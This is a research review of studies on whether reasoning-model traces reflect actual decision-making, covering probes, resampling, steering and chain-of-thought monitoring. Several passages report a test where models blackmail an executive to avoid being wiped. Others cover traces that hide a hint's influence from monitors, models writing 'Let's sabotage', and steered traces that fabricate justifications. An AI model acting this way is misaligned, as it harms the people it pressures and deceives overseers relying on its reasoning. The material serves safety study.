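Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This is sensible, since there is no boundary to find if confidence doesn't rise, but it means the results describe only traces in which reasoning helped.

The second rule should also exclude nearly all traces that end in a wrong answer, including the cases Caldarella and colleagues counted in which a right answer became wrong. A late reflection that causes such a change is a functional step, but the filtered sample should contain almost none of these reflections.

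Another filter removed traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one (for example, 420 and 49 both begin with a 4), because the two are hard to tell apart by the probability of their first token. It removed 57% of Gemma's AIME traces, leaving about 39 of 90.

The stages also depend on hindsight, because the researchers identify the final guess by comparing it with the answer at the end of the same trace. Suppose a model checks its work two-thirds of the way through. If the check finds an error and the answer changes, the boundary will probably fall at the correction, and the check will count as meaningful reasoning. If the same check finds nothing, the boundary will fall earlier, and the check will count as part of the idle remainder. So it is partly true by definition that nothing after the boundary changes the answer.

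Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by corrupting numbers on either side of it in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces, adding or subtracting up to 5. With 20% of the numbers before the boundary corrupted, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the corrupted numbers came after it. With 50% corrupted, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs when the corruption came before the boundary and 72% when it came after.

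The contrast between the two conditions is hard to interpret because they keep different amounts of text. When the team corrupted the earlier part, they also cut off everything after it, so the model had only damaged text to work from. When they corrupted the later part, they kept the whole trace, including an intact first part that was already enough to produce the answer. The same gap could appear even if both parts contained the same information. A fairer test would corrupt the first part and keep the later part intact, to see whether the model can recover the answer from the later checks.

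Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of answers, although the first part contained everything the model needed. The model evidently reads what it writes after the boundary, but that text normally makes no difference because it agrees with the answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern in nine models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed when the right answer had a probability above 0.3. This signal matched the trace at 61.9% of steps, meaning that either the model had committed and the trace had stated the answer, or neither had happened. At 58% of the mismatched steps, the signal hardly moved, and the researchers interpret these steps as text written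 after the model had settled on an answer.

Cutting traces at such steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting the same traces at random, which suggests the model needed little of what followed. The 58% is a less reliable estimate of how much text comes after the model commits to an answer. In 85% of these cases, the signal had not locked on to the answer two or more steps before the trace stated it. Some mismatches may instead come from the right answer appearing in the text, for example in a list of options, while the signal was still low.

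### Comparing activations with the text

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what a probe can read from a model's activations with what a reader can tell from its words. They tested DeepSeek-R1, in an updated version, and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

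- An attention probe combined the activations of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to some than to others.
- Forced answering cut the trace and made the model choose an option.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the option that the model seemed to be heading for, or returned "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, while the monitor's accuracy rose later. The researchers call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if the answer were still open when its activations already point to one. They measure it by subtracting the slope of the probe's accuracy over the trace from the slope of the monitor's. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 20% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and performativity is 0.6. A value near zero means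 the two rise at similar rates.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's results fit the idea that models write out reasoning for show on easy questions but actually reason on hard ones. The evidence from gpt-oss-120b is weaker, since its performativity on GPQA-Diamond was still more than half of its value on MMLU. The measure can also miss a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stays 20 points ahead throughout the trace, both have the same slope and performativity is zero.

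The monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, probably widened the gap on MMLU. Many MMLU questions are easy enough that a reader who tried to solve them would often predict R1's answer before reading any of the trace. So the gap shows that the text doesn't state the answer, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its trace, but some of the gap comes from how predictable the answers were.

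Smaller models seemed to depend on their traces more. In MMLU traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose mostly in the second half. In the full-sized R1, the probe was highly accurate early on. This makes sense if the larger model can recall many of the answers directly.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task determines how performative a trace is, and Li and colleagues also found larger differences between benchmarks than between models. Scalena and colleagues, however, found that the position of the boundary depends mainly on the model. The results may disagree because Scalena and colleagues filtered out the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, and those questions made MMLU look so different from GPQA-Diamond.

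### Do reflections track changes of mind?

The monitor in *Reasoning Theater* also labelled inflections, which are steps where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a realisation. These are the study's equivalent of aha moments. Boppana and colleagues then separated out the responses in which the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Of R1's 522 MMLU responses, 215 met this criterion.

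| Inflections per step in R1's MMLU traces | Confident responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The pattern was similar in gpt-oss-120b, with 0.053 inflections per step in confident responses and 0.096 in others. The researchers take this as a sign that inflections reflect genuine uncertainty. The claim in the paper's abstract is stronger: that inflections appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

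A twofold difference in rate doesn't support "almost exclusively". R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that the confident responses contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the inflections. The other responses didn't necessarily involve a large shift in belief either, since they would include one in which the probe started at 85% and rose steadily. They also probably came from harder questions, which could lead a model to write more reflections whether or not the reflections have any effect.

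If a reflection caused or reported a change of mind, the two should occur close together. To check, Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer within ten steps of an inflection. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, which would fit the idea that reflections describe changes that have already happened. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, inflections seemed to come before shifts, as they would if writing the reflection caused the change. The results also varied with the window size and the shift threshold, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent relationship.

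Scalena and colleagues searched the first three words of each sentence for markers such as "wait", "but" and "check", and found them about equally often before and after the commitment boundary. For example, about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" on either side of the boundary. The word "wait" is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is still open.

These findings can be reconciled. The monitor was instructed to flag only genuine changes of course, whereas a word count includes every "but". Also, one comparison is between confident and less confident responses, while the other is between two parts of the same trace. A model could reflect more on questions that are hard for it and still keep reflecting after it has settled on an answer.

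### Decisions before the trace and at its end

Some decisions can be read from a model's activations before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between calling an external tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They trained linear probes to predict this choice from the activations at a single token in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Before the first reasoning token, AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. It dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and was close to 1 by the end.

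The prompt may explain much of this. One benchmark mixes requests that the available tools can handle with requests they can't, so a classifier that read only the prompt might also predict the decision well. In that case, the probe could be detecting that a tool is suitable rather than that the model has decided to use it.

The team tested for a causal effect by steering the models towards or away from a tool call, using the average difference in activations between the two kinds of case. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was towards or away from a call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't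 play music, but with steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

Traces often included a justification for the altered decision. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on one benchmark, two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the traces, and 53 of those justified the call with made-up facts or user intentions. This shows that a trace can justify a decision caused by something other than the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the decision normally precedes the reasoning, because the team applied the steering throughout the response, not only before it began.

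In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's decision whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation became readable only in the last quarter of its reasoning trace. Before the reasoning began, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the conversation's text. The probe stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the trace, then reached 0.976 at the end. When the researchers trained the same model to decide without reasoning, its decision was readable immediately, with an AUROC of 0.997.

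This contrasts sharply with the tool-use results, and the text-only comparison makes the contrast more convincing. But the probe at the end could be detecting a decision that the model has just written down. A linear probe can also miss information present earlier. In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe predicted R1's answers with 32% accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace, while an attention probe reached 88%. The decision could have been spread over many tokens well before Mendi and Bent could detect it at a single token.

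The other experiment doesn't depend on probes. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The first half of the reasoning therefore moved some decisions towards the one that the full trace produced, so its steps seem to have been functional even though the probe could detect almost nothing about the decision at that point.

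The filler result also shows a weakness of early answering. Without any reasoning, this model chose to speak at nearly every opportunity, and disrupting the trace moved it back towards doing so. A forced answer may therefore differ from the final one because the interruption changed the model's behaviour, rather than because the model was still undecided.

### Why a readable answer can still change

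A probe can predict the final answer well even if the model has not settled on it. Suppose the answer a model favors before reasoning matches its final answer 85% of the time. A probe that detects this early preference will predict the final answer with 85% accuracy before the trace begins. Its errors will be the cases in which reasoning changed the answer, and those cases matter most for judging whether the trace was useful.

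For example, one MMLU question given to R1 concerned the output of a print command in Python 3. The probe initially predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start, and R1 went through all four options three times without any change.

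Before the reasoning began, both traces would have looked like cases where the model already favoured an answer. In the tool-use study, the decision the probe read before the trace matched the one it read at the end in just over 80% of cases, so the early decision was not final and changed in nearly a fifth of them. A model that strongly favours an answer at the start may still need its trace to check whether that answer is right.

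### Are late steps idle or influential?

Studies seem to disagree about where the influential steps fall, mostly because they define influence differently. One finding is that late steps are idle, but Zhao and colleagues found higher True-Thinking Scores for later steps, and Ye and colleagues place the horizon at 70% to 85% of the trace.

The commitment boundary depends on how much the answer's probability rises when the model adds a step to an intact trace. A step that repeats a known answer adds almost nothing. The True-Thinking Score depends on how much false numbers in the step change that probability, and if the step contains the answer, the change can be large. These invented figures show how the two measures can diverge:

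| Step | Rise when the model writes it | Necessity effect | Sufficiency effect | True-Thinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, early in the trace | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| The decisive calculation, in the middle | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| "So the answer is 40", at the end | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Adding the closing sentence doesn't change the answer, but changing the number in it might. The sentence is therefore idle by one measure and highly influential by the other, and both are correct. The corruption test on gpt-oss-20b fits this account, since false numbers after the boundary changed up to 28% of answers, while the original numbers there had changed none. Both measures give the plan a low value, no matter how much it helped the model write the calculation.

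The choice of traces probably contributes too. Zhao and colleagues describe no filter like the one used to locate the commitment boundary, and their score tracks the model's own answer whether it is right or wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that in wrong responses, the most common type of consequential step is the one that states the final answer. In models without reasoning training, the wrong answer often seems to appear at the very end, without earlier steps leading to it. Such late steps could raise the average True-Thinking Score near the end of a trace, but the filter in the commitment boundary study would remove most traces that end in a wrong answer.

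The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that late steps are important in one set of models and useless in another. The rise in probability is the better measure of whether a late "Wait, let me re-check" was worth writing, because it compares the trace with and without the step.

Both measures fail when the answer's probability barely moves. Mendi and Bent found that the probability of their model's chosen action was close to 1 whether its reasoning was present, absent or corrupted. Every step therefore scored near zero, even in traces whose content had affected the decision.

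### Tokens saved by stopping early

Stopping a trace while the model is writing it is a fairer test of whether the answer has settled than cutting a finished trace, because the experimenter can't use the ending to decide where to stop. If the remaining steps don't contribute to the answer, skipping them shouldn't lower accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to recognise the final-guess stage. When the probe detected it, they stopped the trace and made the model answer. A cautious version stopped only after five detections in a row.

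| Model and questions | Rule for stopping | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 95% confidence | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 80% confidence | 50% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | One detection | 39% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | Five in a row | 26% | 98% |

The papers' headline figures are less consistent. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* gives a maximum of 55% in its abstract, which matches the highest savings in its tests of Gemma and Qwen3-14B, but 35% in its conclusion, which matches the highest for gpt-oss-20b.

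Even so, a probe can identify many traces that could stop early. On MATH-500, using the probe worked much better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, which lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 80% to 57%. Stopping early with the probe shortened traces the most on MMLU, where R1 often had the answer from the start.

The accuracy losses show that settled answers are easier to identify in hindsight. With the one-detection rule, gpt-oss-20b typically stopped one sentence after the boundary, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about nine percentage points. Some of that loss must come from traces that the probe stopped before the model had reached its final answer. Waiting for five detections cut the loss to about two points but reduced the token savings by a third. The tradeoff was worst on the ZebraLogic puzzles, where stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered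 accuracy from 97% to 86%.

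## Regenerating the trace, and whether readers can spot the steps that matter

Forcing a model to answer partway through a trace shows its answer at that point, but not how the rest of the trace would have affected the answer. A step such as "Let me convert the number to decimal instead" doesn't change the immediate answer, because the model hasn't converted anything yet, but it may determine the final one. If an experimenter instead changes a figure in the trace, the model has to continue from text it would not have written, so its response may not reveal how it normally uses that figure. Both objections apply to the True-Thinking Score, since Zhao and colleagues alter a step's numbers and then force an answer.

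Resampling deals with both problems. The experimenter keeps the first part of the trace and has the model regenerate the rest many times. The model works only from its own text, and an early step can affect later ones.

### Models react to edits

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested the objection to edits directly in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They gave gpt-oss-20b 256 traces that add two three-digit numbers in stages, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541", and changed a digit in one stage. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that uses the figure should write 641 next. The model followed the altered figure 39.3% of the time, averaged over the stages. Even when it just had to copy out the final sum, it copied the altered one in only about half of the cases.

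For the second addition, the ordinary test understated how much the model normally relies on the number, because the edit itself led the model to rely on it less. The team showed this by repeating the test with the model's attention fixed to patterns recorded on unedited sums, so that it read the altered number as it would normally read the original. The model then followed the alteration 73.3% of the time, more than three times the 21.1% recorded when its attention could adjust. With patterns recorded on other edited sums, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not produce the increase by itself.

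When the model could keep writing after an edit, it usually caught the error. The researchers read 60 continuations. In 44, the model openly corrected the figure, as in "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212". In 14, it reached the right sum without mentioning the error, sometimes through an odd extra step such as "252 + 500 - 325". In the other two, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

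The model can often do three-digit addition without a trace, and the researchers generated the traces from a template, so even the unedited ones were not quite the model's own. Edits also don't always understate a step's role. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that editing a name in the text changed the answer more often than overwriting the model's activations did, perhaps because a swapped made-up name is harder to detect than a wrong sum.

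### Resampling before and after a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance by having the model write the rest of the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence in place of the original. Sometimes the new one means much the same, so the team keeps only the continuations in which it differs. They then compare the final answers in the two sets. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, and $A_{S_i}$ and $A'_{S_i}$ the final answers with and without $S_i$, then

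$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a model is heading for 38 when the right answer is 40, and it writes "Wait, let me count the cases another way". From just after this sentence, 80 of 100 continuations end in 40 and 20 end in 38. From just before it, 40 continuations begin with a similar remark, and the researchers set them aside. Of the remaining 60, 18 end in 40 and 42 in 38. The sentence's importance is

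$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58.$$

If the 40 similar continuations were kept, and 80% of them gave the answer 40, the split before the sentence would be 50–50 and the score would be only 0.22. Early answering could easily give the sentence a score of zero, because the model would still answer 38 immediately after writing it.

The team tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 on ten MATH problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per trace, and had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Calculations had the largest effect when measured by early answering. Under resampling, planning and "uncertainty management" (confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking) mattered most among the common types, while calculation and recall of facts mattered less.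 An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that some of the sentences people call aha moments are functional, but not that every reflection is. Bogdan and colleagues classified sentences such as "Let me verify" separately as self-checking, and these scored lower. They also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so the comparison excludes a model's last rounds of rechecking. The results are therefore consistent with the finding in *First Try Matters* that reflections after the first candidate answer mostly confirm it.

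### A turn that early answering misses

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 12 the model decided to recheck, and in sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which led to the right answer, 19.

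The share of continuations that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers did not show the change, because the model had not yet done the conversion. The improvement apparently came from choosing a different method and not from the decision to recheck alone, since the model could have rechecked by counting four bits per digit again.

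A reflection can also strongly affect the rest of a trace without correcting its answer. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much one sentence raises the chance that a later sentence, or a similar one, appears. In one trace, the model was counting how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number 488 pages. It got 89, one too few, because it had missed a 4 in the units column. It then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", which raised the chance of each of five later checks and doubts by 25 to 32 percentage points. One of these rechecked the hundreds column, which was already right, and raised the chance of the sentence announcing the final answer by 41 points, but that answer was still wrong.

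Like the True-Thinking Score, the importance score has no sign, so it would not distinguish this case from the previous one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* makes this criticism and adds that the score can rise when probability only moves between irrelevant wrong answers.

### What counts as a different sentence

Bogdan and colleagues check whether a replacement sentence differs from the original by converting both into lists of numbers with a small language model and computing their similarity. They count the two sentences as different if the similarity is below 0.8. This threshold is the median for pairs of originals and replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of what the sentences mean.

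This filter may make the score for calculations too low. "So the total is 187" and "So the total is 188" are nearly the same sentence by such a measure, although only one can be right. If the filter discards replacements that differ only in a figure, it removes the cases that would show how much the figure mattered. Calculations also tend to have few replacements that count as different, and according to the paper, estimates are unreliable with fewer than about ten. The low score for calculation is therefore less certain than the high score for planning.

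More basically, a low score from resampling does not show that a step was unnecessary. If a model multiplies two numbers correctly every time, removing the multiplication has no effect because the model writes it again. The step scores near zero even if the model could never have answered without it. Resampling identifies the points where a trace could have gone another way, which are not always the points where the model needed to write something down.

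Bogdan and colleagues found weak support inside the model. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and self-checks. But the correlation between the attention a sentence receives and its effect on later sentences, measured by resampling, was only 0.22, and a sentence's position in the trace also influences its attention score.

The method takes a lot of computation, which limits how widely it can be used. One trace of 144 sentences requires over 14,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long, which helps explain why the study covers ten problems from one subject.

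### Ideas that come back

If a model drops an idea at one point and states it three sentences later, a single round of resampling will underestimate how much the idea matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again from that point each time the idea reappears. They call the number of rounds an idea survives its resilience, and they compute its importance using only continuations where it never returns.

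They applied this to a misbehaviour test in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared most easily, within about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

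The result for plans is partly circular, because a continuation that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. The result for sentences about self-preservation doesn't have this problem, and it is good evidence that they were close to decorative. It is weak evidence about motive, since a model could act to preserve itself without writing that it wants to. Macar and colleagues express a similar reservation. They also studied few prompts.

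### Inserted sentences, hand-written and resampled

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of adding a sentence to a trace. Each sentence expressed something that might deter the model, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Some were hand-written, and some came from another model's traces or from other traces by the same model. For resampled sentences, they had the model write many next sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

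Sentences from the first three sources barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or, in a related scenario, exposed the executive to others. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how often the text immediately after an insertion carried on as if nothing had happened, in percent:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
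|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's trace | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Hand-written | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

Inserted sentences that the same model had written elsewhere did little better than another model's, so fit with the surrounding text seems to matter more than a familiar style. A resampled doubt such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the sentence before it, while a hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. Some of the difference in their effect may therefore come from what the sentences say rather than how natural they are.

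In mathematics the order reversed, and the models ignored hand-written sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Hand-written edits are not always too weak, then, but they may not produce the same result as text the model would have written. The same caution applies to experiments that insert "Wait" where a model was about to stop, because the model might use its own "Wait" differently.

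### The chance of success along a trace

Resampling from many points in one trace produces a curve. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model, continuing from there, ends with the right answer:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t};x)=P(y=y^*\mid c_{<t},x),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $c_{<t}$ the trace so far, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the right one. They estimated it from 128 continuations at each point.

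The paper proves that the potential must rise on average in traces that end correctly, so the rise doesn't show that the steps were good. The shape of each curve is more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct AIME 2024 traces with a sharp rise, with a sharp fall, with a rise only at the very end, and with no substantial falls. It excludes problems that a model always solved.

| Model | Trained for long reasoning | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Late rise only | Steady |
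|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40 | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62 | 9.5 | 14 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46 | 33 | 6 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37 | 40 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55 | 41 | 10 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36 | 18 | 0 | 36 |

In most traces that reached the right answer, the chance of reaching it fell at some points along the way. Bachmann and colleagues write that reasoning models go off on tangents more often, but the two Llama models did so about as often as the two reasoning models. The model family may therefore matter as much as the training.

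Some sharp rises in potential correspond to what a person would call an insight. On a geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B's potential fell when it tried an unhelpful inequality, then rose when it identified two equal lengths and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last jump came from plain arithmetic, although the model had reliably done harder arithmetic just before. Most late rises were lucky guesses. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without progress, then gave the right answer, 80, but wrote that its reasoning did not support it.

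The researchers also gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's trace. Given as little as 20% of the trace, Qwen3-0.6B solved AIME 2025 problems that it had not solved before, even when the trace came from gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different company. The weak model could not access the stronger model's activations, so whatever helped it was in the text. Some openings may have included much of the solution, but that would also be useful content.

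### Similar sentences, different effects

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* asks whether anyone can find the influential steps by reading. It measures a step's "advantage", the change in the probability of the model's eventual answer when the model adds the step:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability before step $a$ and $Q(s,a)$ the probability after it, each estimated from 50 continuations. Unlike the importance score in *Thought Anchors*, advantage has a sign and needs no rule for deciding which sentences differ. A step is "consequential" if it changes the probability durably by more than 10 percentage points.

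Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% to 2.3% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its reasoning mode off and a smaller share with it on. In correct responses with the mode on, calculation and uncertainty management steps were most often consequential. The result for calculation differs from that in *Thought Anchors*, perhaps because a model this small often gets calculations wrong, so getting one right has a large effect on the outcome.

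Two self-checks from one trace show how hard it is to spot the steps that matter. In one, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and proposed another check, which changed nothing. The other read, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." It led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to 94%. The paper calls the two indistinguishable from the text alone. That slightly overstates the case, since only the second names a specific place to look, but a reader would still have to know that the error was there.

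The paper also reports that 61% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step with reasoning mode on, compared with 24% with it off. It concludes that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. The figures don't support that conclusion, because a high chance of success at the start means that the model will probably be right after writing a full trace, and it may need the whole trace to get there.

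### Judges, critics and human readers

To test systematically whether readers can spot consequential steps, the researchers had four language models with up to 32 billion parameters rate every step of Qwen3-1.7B's responses. They then scored how well the ratings picked out those steps, on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations, so the researchers estimated a ceiling by testing half of the continuations against the other half. The best judge scored one-ninth of this ceiling on familiar problem sets and one-sixth on a new one.

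Training models to predict importance from the text helped, but unevenly. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, about half the ceiling of roughly 0.6. On responses with right answers, which are where a genuine aha moment would be, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. Part of the gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

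Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared finding important steps by reading the trace with finding them by probing the model. They took traces in which five models needed their reasoning to answer correctly, and deleted steps until deleting any more would lose the right answer or make the trace implausible. The steps that remained counted as important. When signals from inside the model guided the deletions, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, compared with 31% to 43% when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the deletions from the text alone.

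Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33% of the trace, so Gemini did worse than chance in all ten comparisons. The random procedure had an advantage because it tried to remove every step, while Gemini first chose which steps to consider. But the internal signals did only two to four points better than the random order, and did worse in one comparison.

The team then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, even though they used activations from before the model had written any later steps. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. However, the probes had training examples and Gemini had none, the labels came from the method based on internal signals, and the team left out steps that were hard to classify.

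The text of a trace may also contain more information than Gemini extracted from it. When Nikankin and colleagues fed one model's traces to a different model and trained probes on the second model's activations, the probes were just as accurate. The second model had only the problem and the text to work from, so the information must be recoverable from them. This suggests that asking a language model for its opinion is a poor way to extract that information.

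People don't seem to do any better. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 participants a sentence from a trace and four earlier sentences. Only one of the four would change the later sentence if deleted. Participants picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In one trace about a runner's sprints, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance.

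That test is about wording more than reasoning. The problems came from the easy GSM8K set, and the models solved all of them. Deleting "Hmm" changed the next remark but not the answer. Levy and colleagues therefore show only that people can't predict how a trace will continue after a deletion, not that people can't tell which steps support an answer.

### What a monitor can learn from a trace

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes argue that such monitoring is a valuable but fragile safety measure. They give two reasons why it can work. On hard tasks, a model has to use its trace as working memory, so some of its reasoning must appear in the trace. On easier tasks, it may still tend to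 write its reasoning down even though it doesn't need to.

Decorative steps are a problem for anyone who reads a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. "Let me double-check" is not evidence that the model checked anything, and a page of careful verification is a poor reason to trust the result. In *Reasoning Theater*, a probe could often identify R1's answer to easy questions well before a monitor that read only the text. Korbak and colleagues include altering the trace among the ways to evaluate monitorability, and note that if the answer rarely changes, the reasoning may be performative. They also suggest checking whether methods that examine the model's internals also pick out the words a monitor treats as important.

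But a sentence that states a plan to deceive someone is a warning to a monitor even if deleting it would change nothing. Such a plan can score near zero under resampling because the model tends so strongly toward it that it writes the plan again every time. Korbak and colleagues point to models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving, which helped monitors catch more misbehaviour than they could by watching actions alone. Discarding sentences with low causal scores before a monitor reads the trace could therefore remove useful evidence.

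Influences that the trace never mentions are harder to catch. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put longer and longer portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across the full set of traces, models given a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. A monitor looking for one false statement would probably miss this influence, because part of the evidence is the absence of reflections.

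Comparing many traces can reveal a bias that isn't apparent in a single trace. In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose applications differed only in the name. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such traces. Yet differences in the kinds of sentence that appeared accounted on average for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men across eight résumés, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight. Finding this pattern took 500 traces for each résumé and name.

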